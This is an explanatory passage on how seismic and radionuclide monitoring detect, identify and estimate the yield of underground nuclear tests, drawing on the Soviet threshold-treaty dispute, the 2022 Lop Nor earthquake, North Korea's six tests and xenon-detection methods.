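| 3.0 | 59,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 |
| 4.0 | 7,500 | 550 | 183 |
| 5.0 | 950 | 70 | 23 |

The number of earthquakes worldwide follows the formula log₁₀ N = 7.47 − 0.9 mb, where N is the number per year of magnitude mb or greater. Lowering the magnitude threshold by one unit therefore includes about eight times as many earthquakes. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock has a magnitude of about 4.5, and nearly 3,000 earthquakes a year are at least that large.

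The Office of Technology Assessment found that analysts could classify more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes from location and depth alone. About two-thirds of Soviet earthquakes, for example, happened under the sea, where hydrophones would have picked up a nuclear explosion in the water. Others were under cities or in places with no sign of human activity.

Depth helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes because nobody can place a bomb very far down. Earthquakes can occur as deep as 700 kilometres. The deepest nuclear test took place at about 2.5 kilometres, and almost nobody has drilled deeper than 10 kilometres. Because depth estimates are uncertain, the Office of Technology Assessment's rule was to treat an event as definitely an earthquake if it was clearly deeper than 15 kilometres.

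Seismologists can measure the depth of a source from an echo. Some of the energy travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and follows the first wave to the distant station. The delay is roughly twice the depth divided by the speed of the wave. In rock where the wave travels at 6 kilometres per second, the delay is almost seven seconds for an earthquake at 20 kilometres. For an explosion at 700 metres it is about a quarter of a second, so the echo overlaps the first wave. If analysts find a clear echo several seconds after the first wave, they can rule out an explosion. This works for small events as well as large ones if the records are good enough. But many earthquakes are shallow, and for these analysts have to use other features of the waves.

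An explosion pushes outward on the rock all around it, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. The first movement of the ground from an explosion should therefore be away from the source at every station, whereas an earthquake pushes the ground away in some directions and pulls it toward the source in others. A clear pull at even one station is strong evidence of an earthquake. A push at every station does not prove an explosion, because there may be no stations in the directions where an earthquake would have pulled. With small events, noise often hides the first movement.

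The sliding also affects the balance between P waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, and S waves, which shake it from side to side. An outward push produces mostly P waves. A sliding fault produces mostly S waves, and in a simple model of an earthquake the P waves are only about a fifth as strong. In the early 1960s, researchers found that some explosions produced a lot of sideways shaking, though they had expected almost none. One reason is that an explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which then moves as it would in an earthquake. Explosions still tend to have a higher ratio of P to S waves, but the ratio at a single station can be badly misleading because it also depends on the path the waves take. *Regional phase excitation and propagation in the Lop Nor region* found that the strength of one type of P wave varied by a factor of 20 across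 a group of stations in Kyrgyzstan less than 200 kilometres wide.

For shallow events, the Office of Technology Assessment considered comparing two magnitudes the most reliable test. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures waves with a frequency of about one cycle per second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures waves that travel along the Earth's surface at about one cycle every 20 seconds. An explosion is small and abrupt, so it puts more of its energy into the higher-frequency waves. An earthquake breaks a larger area of rock and produces more of the lower-frequency ones. An earthquake therefore usually has a larger Ms than an explosion with the same mb, and the two form separate groups when seismologists plot the magnitudes of many events against each other.

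Some explosions in Nevada fell between the earthquake and explosion groups, and the dividing line works best if analysts draw it from past events in the same region. Below about mb 4.5, distant stations often cannot detect surface waves, especially those from explosions, which are weaker than those from earthquakes. Analysts can also compare the strength of the P waves at two frequencies, which does not require surface waves, although this method was still under development in 1988.

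No single test is reliable enough to use alone. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the tests together would allow stations outside the Soviet Union to identify events down to the size of a one-kiloton explosion, if nobody tried to hide the explosion.

### The Lop Nor event of February 2022

On 27 February 2022, seismometers recorded a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nor. An explosion of about 3 kilotons in hard rock would have produced the same magnitude. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) tried to determine what the event was.

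They located the event jointly with past Chinese tests whose positions were well known, and put it about 25 kilometres northwest of the site's test tunnels. That distance did not rule out a nuclear test, since China could have dug a new tunnel outside the old area.

The depth was much more informative. EMSC (2022), a European earthquake information service, had listed it as 10 kilometres, a value that earthquake catalogues often use when the data do not determine the depth. Under the 15-kilometre rule, that was too shallow to rule out an explosion. Gibbons and colleagues used good records from stations in the region to calculate a depth of 20 to 25 kilometres, which is too deep for anyone to have placed a bomb. Echoes recorded by stations in Alaska agreed with this depth.

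They also found that the waves were best explained by a reverse fault, in which one block of rock rides up over another. Sliding on a fault accounted for 72 percent of the source, and there was almost no change in volume. By contrast, *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment* (Pasyanos, 2021) reports that outward expansion made up 72 to 85 percent of the source for the six North Korean nuclear tests.

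The rest of the evidence also pointed to an earthquake. The waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the area than those of past nuclear tests. They were clear in central Asia and Alaska but weaker at stations in China, Europe and Australia, probably because a fault sends out stronger waves in some directions than in others. With a smaller event, this uneven pattern could mean that some of the stations best placed to check it detect nothing.

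### Mining and quarry blasts

Chemical explosions are harder than earthquakes to distinguish from nuclear explosions, because they also push outward from a small source. They are also common. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) estimates that industrialised countries use about 5 million tonnes of explosive a year. It also estimates that a few hundred blasts a year use more than 1,000 tonnes each and that thousands use between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. If all of these shook the ground as efficiently as a single charge in hard rock, stations would detect several blasts an hour with magnitudes between 3 and 3.5. In the early 1990s, some experts feared that the number of blasts would overwhelm efforts to monitor a test ban.

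The earthquake catalogues contain only about a hundredth as many blasts as this calculation predicts. Mines and quarries usually divide a large charge among many holes and fire them a fraction of a second apart, which breaks the rock better and causes less shaking nearby. Khalturin and colleagues found that such blasts usually have magnitudes 1.5 to 2 units below the maximum for their total charge. The maximum for 1,000 tonnes is about 4.6, so a typical industrial blast of that size would have a magnitude of about 2.6 to 3.1.

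This method of firing can also leave a recognisable pattern in the high-frequency waves. Analysts who find the pattern can conclude that the blast was industrial, but its absence does not rule that out. Khalturin and colleagues knew of a few places where charges of several hundred tonnes produced waves only about half a unit below the maximum, and suggested that monitors pay special attention to these places.

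### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the yield of a test, monitors begin with the P wave on each station's record. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the usual formula:

mb = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and C corrects for the distance to the source. Seismologists average the result over many stations. They then need a second formula, which they get by comparing the magnitudes of past explosions with yields that they know from other evidence. For the hard rock of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, Khalturin and colleagues quote this one:

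mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. For 150 kilotons the logarithm is 2.18, which gives a magnitude of about 6.1. Turning the formula around gives the yield:

Y = 10^((mb − 4.45)/0.75)

Small errors in magnitude become much larger errors in yield. An error of 0.1 units changes the estimated yield by about 36 percent.

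A formula from one test site can be badly wrong at another. For explosions in hard, wet rock in Nevada, the corresponding formula is:

mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

By this formula, a 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of only about 5.7, because the Earth's mantle is unusually hot there and weakens the P waves that pass through it. The cooler mantle under Kazakhstan weakens them less. For a 150-kiloton Soviet test there, the Nevada formula would therefore give an estimate of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the real yield.

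This difference also helps explain a dispute from 1960. The Soviet delegation at the Geneva negotiations said that a 660-tonne chemical explosion in Central Asia had produced the same seismic signal as a 5-kiloton explosion would under Rainier's conditions. The American physicist Albert Latter did not believe it because the delegation had given no details to confirm it. By the two formulas above, 660 tonnes at Semipalatinsk would match about 3 kilotons in hard Nevada rock. Rainier was in volcanic tuff, a softer rock that usually transmits less energy, so 5 kilotons is plausible.

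The strength of the waves also depends on conditions right around the bomb. Pasyanos's model suggests that gas-filled pores can affect it more than the type of rock does. Even within Shagan River, one part of the Semipalatinsk site, Ringdal (1989) found a difference of about 0.13 to 0.15 magnitude units between the southwest and the northeast. Analysts who ignored this would overestimate yields by about 50 percent in one area relative to the other. Surface waves pass through less of the mantle, but *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) found that their strength depends significantly on how deep the bomb is, which makes them a poor guide to yield.

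### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

The United States and the Soviet Union began to observe the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons in 1976, long before they ratified the treaty. The American formula for estimating yields came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and the mantle weakens P waves in both regions. A 1965 American test in Alaska, called Longshot, had already shown that the formula could greatly overestimate yields elsewhere. The bomb's yield was 80 kilotons, and the formula gave 300.

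AFTAC, the US Air Force's monitoring center, soon reported Soviet tests well above the limit, and President Jimmy Carter's administration protested privately. In 1977 AFTAC's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for geology. But according to van der Vink and Paine, they chose a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to make sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests. The Reagan administration later repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

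Supporters of the accusation were suspicious of even the smaller correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, and that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to reach about twice the limit. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) instead blamed the apparent violations on a failure to account properly for geology.

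The published formulas show how correcting for only half the difference between the Soviet and American test sites could produce such an excess. At 150 kilotons, the magnitudes for Semipalatinsk and Nevada differ by about 0.4 units. If analysts subtracted only 0.2 from the Soviet magnitude and then used the Nevada formula, they would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at about 260 kilotons. The official formula was secret, so this is only an illustration, but the result is close to the factor of two that the Heritage Foundation considered evidence of cheating.

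Random error confused the argument further. American officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test with a true yield of 150 kilotons, this means that 95 percent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300, and half will be above the 150-kiloton limit even if the correction for geology is perfect. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300, which made it sound as if the Soviet Union could safely test at that size. But a 300-kiloton test would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being estimated at more than 600. A state planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go.

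Analysts could also reduce the error by measuring different types of waves. If they have Z independent methods, each accurate to within a factor K, the combined factor F is:

F = e^(ln K/√Z)

Combining three methods that each estimate yield to within a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best estimate of the geological correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain.

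The treaty already gave both sides a way to correct their formulas. After ratification, each was to give the other the yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site. But the United States delayed ratification, so the exchange did not happen until 1988. President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. An error of one metre in the cable's position changes an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also doesn't work for secret tests, because somebody has to install the cable beforehand.

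The two governments compared the methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said in a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness. But CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported an estimate of 140 kilotons based on readings from distant Soviet seismometers. American officials insisted that the test had been within the limit.

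Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated the Soviet explosion at 118 kilotons using records from four stations within 750 kilometres. They relied on the Lg wave, which stays in the Earth's crust and so avoids the mantle that weakens P waves under Nevada. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A Norwegian array had recorded usable Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy the Reagan administration said CORRTEX would have.

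Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Neither was neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union with Soviet scientists, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. They also had to trust the Soviet journal's figures. Still, Longshot and the Lg measurements support their technical case, and the accusation of violations depended heavily on a correction that the government's reviewers had deliberately set low. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" from the accusation, and the Senate approved the treaty that September.

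### Six tests in North Korea

Seismologists easily identified all six North Korean nuclear tests as explosions, although only some of the tests released detectable xenon. Estimates of their yields vary widely because North Korea has never given outsiders the data needed to calibrate a formula for converting magnitude to yield at its test site. The table gives magnitudes from the US Geological Survey (USGS) and the CTBTO and the range of published yields, as compiled in *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests* (Voytan, Lay and colleagues, 2019). The last column applies the paper's formula for the site, mb = 4.13 + 0.9 log₁₀ Y, to the USGS magnitudes.

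| Date | mb, USGS | mb, CTBTO | Published yields (kilotons) | Yield from site formula (kilotons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.5–2 | 1.5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 1–10.5 | 4.3 |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.5–32.5 | 12 |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2–24.4 | 12 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3–115 | 20 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 30–300 | 260 |

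The CTBTO's magnitudes are 0.2 units lower than the USGS ones for every test, which changes the yield estimated with the site formula by a factor of about 1.7. The choice of formula matters most for the smallest test. The Semipalatinsk formula would put the 2006 test at 0.6 kilotons, less than half the figure in the table, but the 2017 test at about 290 kilotons, fairly close to the table's figure.

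The depth of the bombs is another source of uncertainty. North Korea tested in tunnels under mountains, and published estimates of the depth range from 200 to 800 metres. The weight of the rock above holds back the explosion, so a larger bomb at greater depth can produce the same waves as a smaller one closer to the surface.

The relative sizes are much more certain, because waves from all six tests followed almost the same paths to each station. Voytan and colleagues divided each test's waves by those of the 2017 test at the same station, which largely cancelled the effects of the path. At high frequencies, the 2017 waves were about 35 times as strong as those from 2006. The 2017 bomb was clearly much more powerful than the others, although nobody outside North Korea knows its exact yield.

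Analysts also cannot tell from a yield estimate how large an explosion the designers intended. Many observers called the 2006 test a failure because it released only about a kiloton, but later information indicated that the planned yield was just 4 kilotons, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Backgrounder*.

### Matching new records against old ones

Two events of the same kind in nearly the same place produce almost identical records at any given station, because their waves pass through the same rock. Monitors can use this to find events too weak for the ordinary detector. They take the record of a known event as a template and have a computer slide it along new data, calculating at each position how well the two shapes match:

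C = Σ xᵢmᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ mᵢ²)

Here mᵢ are the successive values of ground motion in the template and xᵢ are those in the new data. The correlation coefficient C is 1 if the two signals have identical shapes, even if one is much weaker, and close to 0 if the shapes are unrelated. Seismologists call this comparison waveform cross-correlation.

An ordinary detector measures only the strength of the ground motion, so it can find a wave only if the wave is stronger than the noise. Cross-correlation uses the whole shape of the signal, which random noise is unlikely to match by chance over many cycles. Kitov notes that this method can find a signal in computer-generated noise ten times as strong as the signal. Real noise is less random, which makes detection harder, especially after a large earthquake, when the aftershocks all produce similar waves.

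Some noise will still match the template by chance. Kitov, who used the method to look for the disputed event of June 2020, set it to allow about one detection per minute at each station, or 1,440 a day. Nearly all of these must be false, so the program keeps a possible event only if detections at several stations fit the same place and time, each arriving within two seconds of the predicted time. It also gives more weight to stations that have often recorded earlier events in the area.

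Kitov reports that this approach can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten. In trials at the International Data Centre, analysts reviewed the automatic results and confirmed 50 to 70 percent more events than the official bulletin contained, all of which met the bulletin's normal criteria. In the region around Lop Nor, the bulletin appears to be complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, so there are many smaller events to find.

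The method's main limitation is that it needs a template from a nearby event. The known event usually has to be within several kilometres of the new one for stations in the region, though tens of kilometres may be close enough for very distant stations. An earthquake template may also match an explosion poorly, because the two produce different waves. Cross-correlation is therefore most useful at established test sites, where records of past explosions exist. A state's first test at a new site would be much harder to detect this way.

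## Proving that an explosion was nuclear: radioactive particles and xenon

Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a large chemical charge produces much the same waves as a nuclear bomb. The CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* states that wave records cannot reliably distinguish the two. This hardly matters for very large explosions, because nobody could plausibly pack 100,000 tonnes of explosive into a tunnel. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a yield of only about a kiloton, and a government that wanted to bluff could have produced a similar signal with chemical explosives.

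Radioactive fission products can show that an explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives don't produce them. They can also come from a reactor or a plant that makes medical isotopes, so analysts have to rule those sources out.

### A day's air on a filter

The treaty's particulate stations collect airborne particles on filters, as American weather planes did in 1949. A pump forces air through a filter, which traps more than 85 percent of the particles that reach it, according to the CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*. After a day, the station replaces the filter and leaves the used one for 24 hours while most of the natural radioactivity from radon dies away. A detector then measures the filter's remaining radioactivity for another 24 hours. If the station starts collecting on Monday morning, the result is ready on Thursday morning.

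The Geiger counters of 1949 could only count radiation, so chemists had to separate the elements to find out what was on a filter. A modern detector also records the energy of each gamma ray. Every isotope that emits gamma rays emits them at its own known energies, so a plot of counts against energy shows which isotopes are present and how much of each.

The station sends this plot to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software lists the isotopes and an analyst corrects the list. The centre sorts the samples into five levels. Samples at levels 1 and 2 contain only natural radioactivity. Level 3 covers man-made isotopes that turn up regularly at that station, such as the traces of the 1986 Chornobyl accident that some European stations still record. Samples at levels 4 and 5 contain isotopes that a nuclear explosion would produce, and a level 5 sample may contain several of them.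 The centre sends every level 5 sample to two of the network's laboratories, which can take seven days to analyse it. Their more specialised equipment gives a more thorough result, and using two laboratories guards against a mistake at the station.

Detecting radioactive particles works well for explosions in the air and shallow underground ones. A well-contained underground test releases no particles, so monitors have to look for a gas instead.

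### Why xenon gets out

The rock that traps the other debris lets some xenon through, because xenon is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. Rain does not wash it out of the air. Some may escape at once, when the pressure of the explosion drives gas through cracks. More can follow weeks later, when a fall in atmospheric pressure draws gas up through the ground, or when workers open a tunnel.

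Monitors look for four radioactive forms of xenon, known together as radioxenon. The letter m marks a nucleus that still holds extra energy, which it later gives off as radiation. The half-lives below come from De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming no new xenon forms.

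| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 7 days | Left after 55 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 0.0003% | none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.20 days | 11% | 0.000003% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 40% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 66% | 4% |

These half-lives suit the purpose. The longer-lived isotopes last long enough to reach a distant station, but none lasts long enough to build up in the atmosphere from year to year. (Krypton-85, another fission gas, does build up, and it is more useful for finding plants that extract plutonium.)

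### Counting a hundred atoms

A noble-gas station has to separate a tiny amount of xenon from a lot of air. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) describes how a Swedish system called SAUNA II does this. Over 12 hours, the system dries and compresses about 15 cubic metres of air and passes it through columns of charcoal and other absorbent material, which trap the xenon. It then removes carbon dioxide, water and radon, and measures how much ordinary xenon remains. Because ordinary xenon makes up a fixed share of the atmosphere, this measurement shows how much air the sample represents. The whole sample is no more than 1.4 millilitres of gas.

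The xenon then goes into a small, hollow plastic cell that lights up when an electron hits it. A crystal around the cell detects gamma rays and X-rays. Decaying radioxenon usually gives off an electron together with a gamma ray or X-ray, so the system excludes most stray radiation by counting only the events that both detectors register at the same time.

Stations report activity in millibecquerels per cubic metre (mBq/m³). One becquerel is one decay per second, so at 1 mBq/m³ a cubic metre of air has one decay about every 17 minutes. *Antineutrino Detectors Remain Impractical for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, a 2020 comparison of detection methods, gives a detection limit of 0.15 mBq/m³ for a system called Xenon International. For xenon-133, this is about 100 atoms in a cubic metre of air. If a machine captured all the xenon from 15 cubic metres of such air, the sample would produce only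 about eight decays an hour.

Newer machines take in more air in less time. SAUNA III processes 40 cubic metres every six hours (Aldener, Axelsson and colleagues, *SAUNA III*, 2023). Shorter sampling periods date a plume's arrival more precisely and improve the chance of catching xenon-135 before it decays. To check the SAUNA III station in Stockholm, Söderström, Aldener and Fritioff remeasured 91 of its samples in a laboratory, typically for 11 hours instead of six (*Laboratory measurements of radioxenon samples from an IMS station*).

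The CTBTO installed five new-generation systems in 2025. At the end of that year, 14 systems still lacked certification, although six of them were in place. Only five of the network's laboratories were certified to measure xenon.

### Bomb, reactor or medical-isotope plant

Tracerlab ruled out a reactor accident in 1949 by distinguishing fission in an instant from fission over months. Xenon isotopes also show this difference. In a reactor running steadily, an isotope's activity depends on how fast it forms, not on its half-life. After an explosion, the short-lived isotopes are far more active than the others until they decay away.

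Suppose that fission makes equal numbers of xenon-135 and xenon-133 atoms, which is close to the truth. In this simple picture the two are equally active in a steady reactor, so the ratio of their activities is 1. Just after an explosion, the ratio is the inverse of the ratio of their half-lives:

R = (5.25 × 24 hours) / 9.14 hours ≈ 13.8

The ratio then halves about every ten hours. After a day and a half it falls to 1, and the bomb's gas would look like gas fresh from a reactor. Analysts therefore can't tell the two apart from one ratio unless they know how old the gas is.

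Analysts can solve this by using a second pair, xenon-133m and xenon-131m. By the same reasoning, their ratio starts out 11.84 / 2.20, or 5.4, times as high in a bomb as in a reactor. After a day and a half it is still 3.6 times as high, so bomb gas and reactor gas now match on one ratio but not on the other. If analysts plot one ratio against the other on logarithmic scales, the two gases follow separate parallel lines as they age, so they never match on both ratios.

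The real differences are often larger. Xenon-131m forms slowly, from iodine with a half-life of eight days, so very little of it exists soon after an explosion. Xenon-135 is scarce in reactor emissions because it absorbs neutrons inside the reactor and decays while the plant holds the gas. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes* gives a ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 after an underground explosion of up to 10,000 times that of a reactor release.

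Kalinowski and colleagues (2010), in *Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources*, used reactor records, computer simulations and releases from underground tests in Nevada to draw a dividing line on this kind of plot. The Fukushima accident in 2011 provided a real test of the line. *Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations* (Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) shows that a few samples from the Takasaki station in Japan contained all four isotopes from the damaged reactors and fell on the reactor side.

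The method has two serious limits. First, it needs xenon-135, which is practically gone within a week, and De Meutter and colleagues wrote in 2018 that stations rarely if ever measured all four isotopes in one sample. Second, it is poor at distinguishing explosions from medical-isotope plants. These plants irradiate uranium for only about 2 to 11 days to make molybdenum-99, which hospitals use for scans, and then dissolve the uranium and extract the molybdenum. The irradiation is too short for the xenon to reach the isotope ratios found in a power reactor. *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle*, a 2020 study of a possible additional gas to monitor, notes that the plants' emissions can have the same isotope ratios as those of a nuclear explosion.

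### Running the weather backward

Isotope ratios help to show what kind of source released the gas. To find out where it was, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, a computer simulation of how wind carries and dilutes a substance. The basic relation is simple:

C = S × M

C is the concentration at the station, S is the amount released, and M is a dilution factor that depends on the weather, the place and the time of release.

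The usual program, Flexpart, can run in reverse, following imaginary particles from the station at the time of the sample back along the recorded winds. This gives M for each square of a map at intervals of a few hours. For each square, analysts then calculate which releases would best reproduce all the measurements and score how badly the result fits. Samples with no xenon also count against any source whose plume should have reached that station.

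The same relation can be used to estimate the size of a leak. After North Korea's 2006 test, Ringbom and colleagues measured about 0.007 Bq/m³ of xenon-133 in South Korea, and a transport model gave a dilution factor of about 10⁻¹⁶ per cubic metre. Dividing the concentration by the dilution factor gives a release of about 7 × 10¹³ Bq. A one-kiloton explosion produces about 10¹⁶ Bq of xenon-133, so roughly 0.7 percent of it would have had to escape. Ringbom and colleagues considered that realistic, though very uncertain.

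Much of the uncertainty comes from the weather data. For the 2013 test, De Meutter and colleagues ran the model with 51 slightly different versions of the weather, all equally consistent with the observations. They used 57 measurements from four stations and checked which sources remained possible in at least 95 percent of the runs. Two areas in East Asia fitted the xenon-133 data, one around the North Korean test site and one near the border between China and Mongolia.

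The Chinese-Mongolian border fitted better when the analysts gave weak readings heavy weight, and the test site fitted better when they let the strongest readings dominate. Weak readings are more likely to come from civilian sources, which favours the second approach, and the xenon-131m data also pointed to the test site as the single most likely source. The agenda of a CTBTO workshop in November 2026 included how to express the uncertainty from such choices and how to estimate the civilian background.

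Analysts seldom have to find the source with the model alone, because seismic stations have usually already supplied the place and time of the explosion. They then only need to check whether gas from there could have reached the detector. The seismic location cannot show when the gas escaped, though, and in North Korea it sometimes escaped weeks after the explosion.

### What North Korea's tests released

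Two days after North Korea's October 2006 nuclear test, a Swedish team was running a mobile sampler in South Korea, close to the border. The team collected five samples and sent them to Stockholm for analysis. The highest contained 7 mBq/m³ of xenon-133. To measure the normal background level, Ringbom and colleagues installed a permanent system at the same place and took 82 more samples between November and January. These averaged 0.24 mBq/m³ and never exceeded 0.9. The last of the original five samples also contained xenon-131m, in a proportion that no test could have produced, so some of that gas probably came from a civilian source such as medical isotope production. But the xenon-133 peak is hard to explain without the test, because there were very few other possible sources upwind.

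The network found no xenon after the May 2009 explosion, even though it was larger than the first. The CTBTO points out that the seismic evidence alone would have justified an on-site inspection if the treaty had been in force.

North Korea announced no test in May 2010, but between 13 and 22 May stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia recorded an unusual set of isotopes. They included xenon-133 and xenon-135 in South Korea and barium-140 on a filter in Okinawa. Barium is a solid, but it forms from very short-lived xenon gas, which could have leaked out in the first moments after an explosion. De Geer argued in 2012, and again in *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, that the source was a small secret test on 11 May. *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (Wright, 2013) examined this claim, which remains disputed, using transport models and xenon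 calculations.

For three weeks after North Korea's nuclear test in February 2013, stations in and around Japan recorded nothing significant, according to *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*, from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA). About 55 days after the explosion, the station at Takasaki, some 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m together. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia picked up lower levels a few days later.

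One Takasaki sample, from 8 April, contained 3.05 mBq/m³ of xenon-133 and 0.57 mBq/m³ of xenon-131m, a ratio of 5.35. Xenon-133 decays faster, so the ratio falls as the gas ages. Liu and colleagues compared the ratio with a model in which the xenon stays mixed with the iodine that produces it. The true age was 54.5 days, but the model gave about 47 days for a uranium bomb and 45 or 46 for a plutonium bomb, with an uncertainty of about two and a half days.

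The error is probably too large to have come from the measurement. One possible reason is that much of the iodine sank into the molten rock, where the xenon-131m it produced remained trapped. The gas that escaped would then have contained too little xenon-131m and looked younger than it was. The uranium and plutonium results were also too close for the ratio to reveal which material the bomb contained.

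Liu and colleagues found similar ratios in everyday samples from Takasaki. The April samples were unusual because both isotopes were well above their normal levels at the same time. When the CTBTO (2013) announced the detection on 23 April, it said that the gas could have come from the test, but that it was still trying to rule out other sources, such as a reactor. The case that the gas came from the test rests on the combination of the isotope levels, the approximate date, the winds and the known explosion.

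Analysts also disagree about how many times the gas was released. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, needed more than one release to explain all the measurements, and Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the ratios at the two stations. De Meutter and colleagues found only one clear release, between 4 and 7 April.

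About six weeks after North Korea's January 2016 test, five consecutive samples at Takasaki contained raised levels of xenon-133 but no other radioxenon. In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* (2017), De Meutter, Camps and colleagues calculated that any xenon-131m from the test would have been just below the detection limit, so failing to detect it was not evidence against a test. They also found that a leak from the test site could explain the readings, but no single distant civilian source operating normally could. However, they could not exclude a source near the station. Takasaki had recorded six peaks above 1 mBq/m³ in 2015, and they could not link any of them to North Korea.

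Less than a week after North Korea's September 2016 test, South Korea's nuclear regulator reported that it had found no radioactive contamination, according to Sputnik's *Seoul Finds No Traces of Radionuclides After Pyongyang's Nuke Test* (2016). That was early, given how long radioactive xenon had taken to appear after the two previous tests.

After North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, South Korea found xenon-133 nine times with a detector on land and four times with mobile equipment off its east coast, The Japan Times (2017) reported. South Korea's regulator attributed the gas to the test but could not say whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed. It had not found the other isotopes it needed to tell, according to the Associated Press' *The Latest* (2017). It also could not work out the yield from the amount of xenon, because a large bomb in a tight tunnel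 can leak less than a small one in cracked rock.

Xenon is therefore strong evidence that the 2006 and 2013 tests were nuclear, and weaker evidence for the January 2016 and 2017 tests. Few people doubt that all six tests were nuclear, but for some of them that belief depends on the size of the explosion and North Korea's announcements.

### Sealed tunnels

The 2009 result shows that a test can leave no detectable gas, whether or not anyone planned it. Part of the explanation may be what people do at the site afterwards. Kalinowski and colleagues analysed 102 releases from underground tests in Nevada for which good records existed. All of them resulted from work at the site, such as clearing gas from tunnels or drilling for samples, between 31.5 hours and 24.5 days after the explosion. A state that wants to hide a test can leave the tunnel shut, although it then gets no samples.

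A detector close to the site would be much harder to defeat. The comparison that set out Xenon International's detection limit also estimates that a xenon detector 50 kilometres away could register a one-kiloton test even if only 1.5 billionths of the gas escaped. This estimate assumes average dilution. In most cases the detector would have to stand on the testing country's territory, so it would suit states that had agreed to let each other monitor their test sites.

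### The civilian background

Better detectors do not help much where civilian xenon is in the air. Ringbom and colleagues measured an average background of 0.24 mBq/m³ in South Korea, which is above the detection limit of a modern system. A more sensitive detector there would record weak plumes from tests, but also many more plumes from reactors and isotope plants.

*Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) identifies medical-isotope production as the main source of background radioactive xenon worldwide. A nuclear power reactor in Europe or North America typically releases between 10⁷ and 10¹¹ Bq of xenon-133 a day. Isotope plants release it in short bursts, some of which reach 10¹⁵ Bq within hours, about 14 times the estimated leak from the 2006 test. The location of new plants therefore matters. In *Potential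 impact of releases from a new Molybdenum-99 production facility*, Bowyer, Eslinger and colleagues (2014) studied how a plant near the Korean peninsula would affect monitoring in one of the places where it is most needed.

Isotope plants can trap more of their xenon before it reaches the chimney, and they can report their releases so that analysts can subtract them. Hoffman and Berg caution that research reactors and power stations would leave a substantial background even if the isotope plants cut their emissions sharply.

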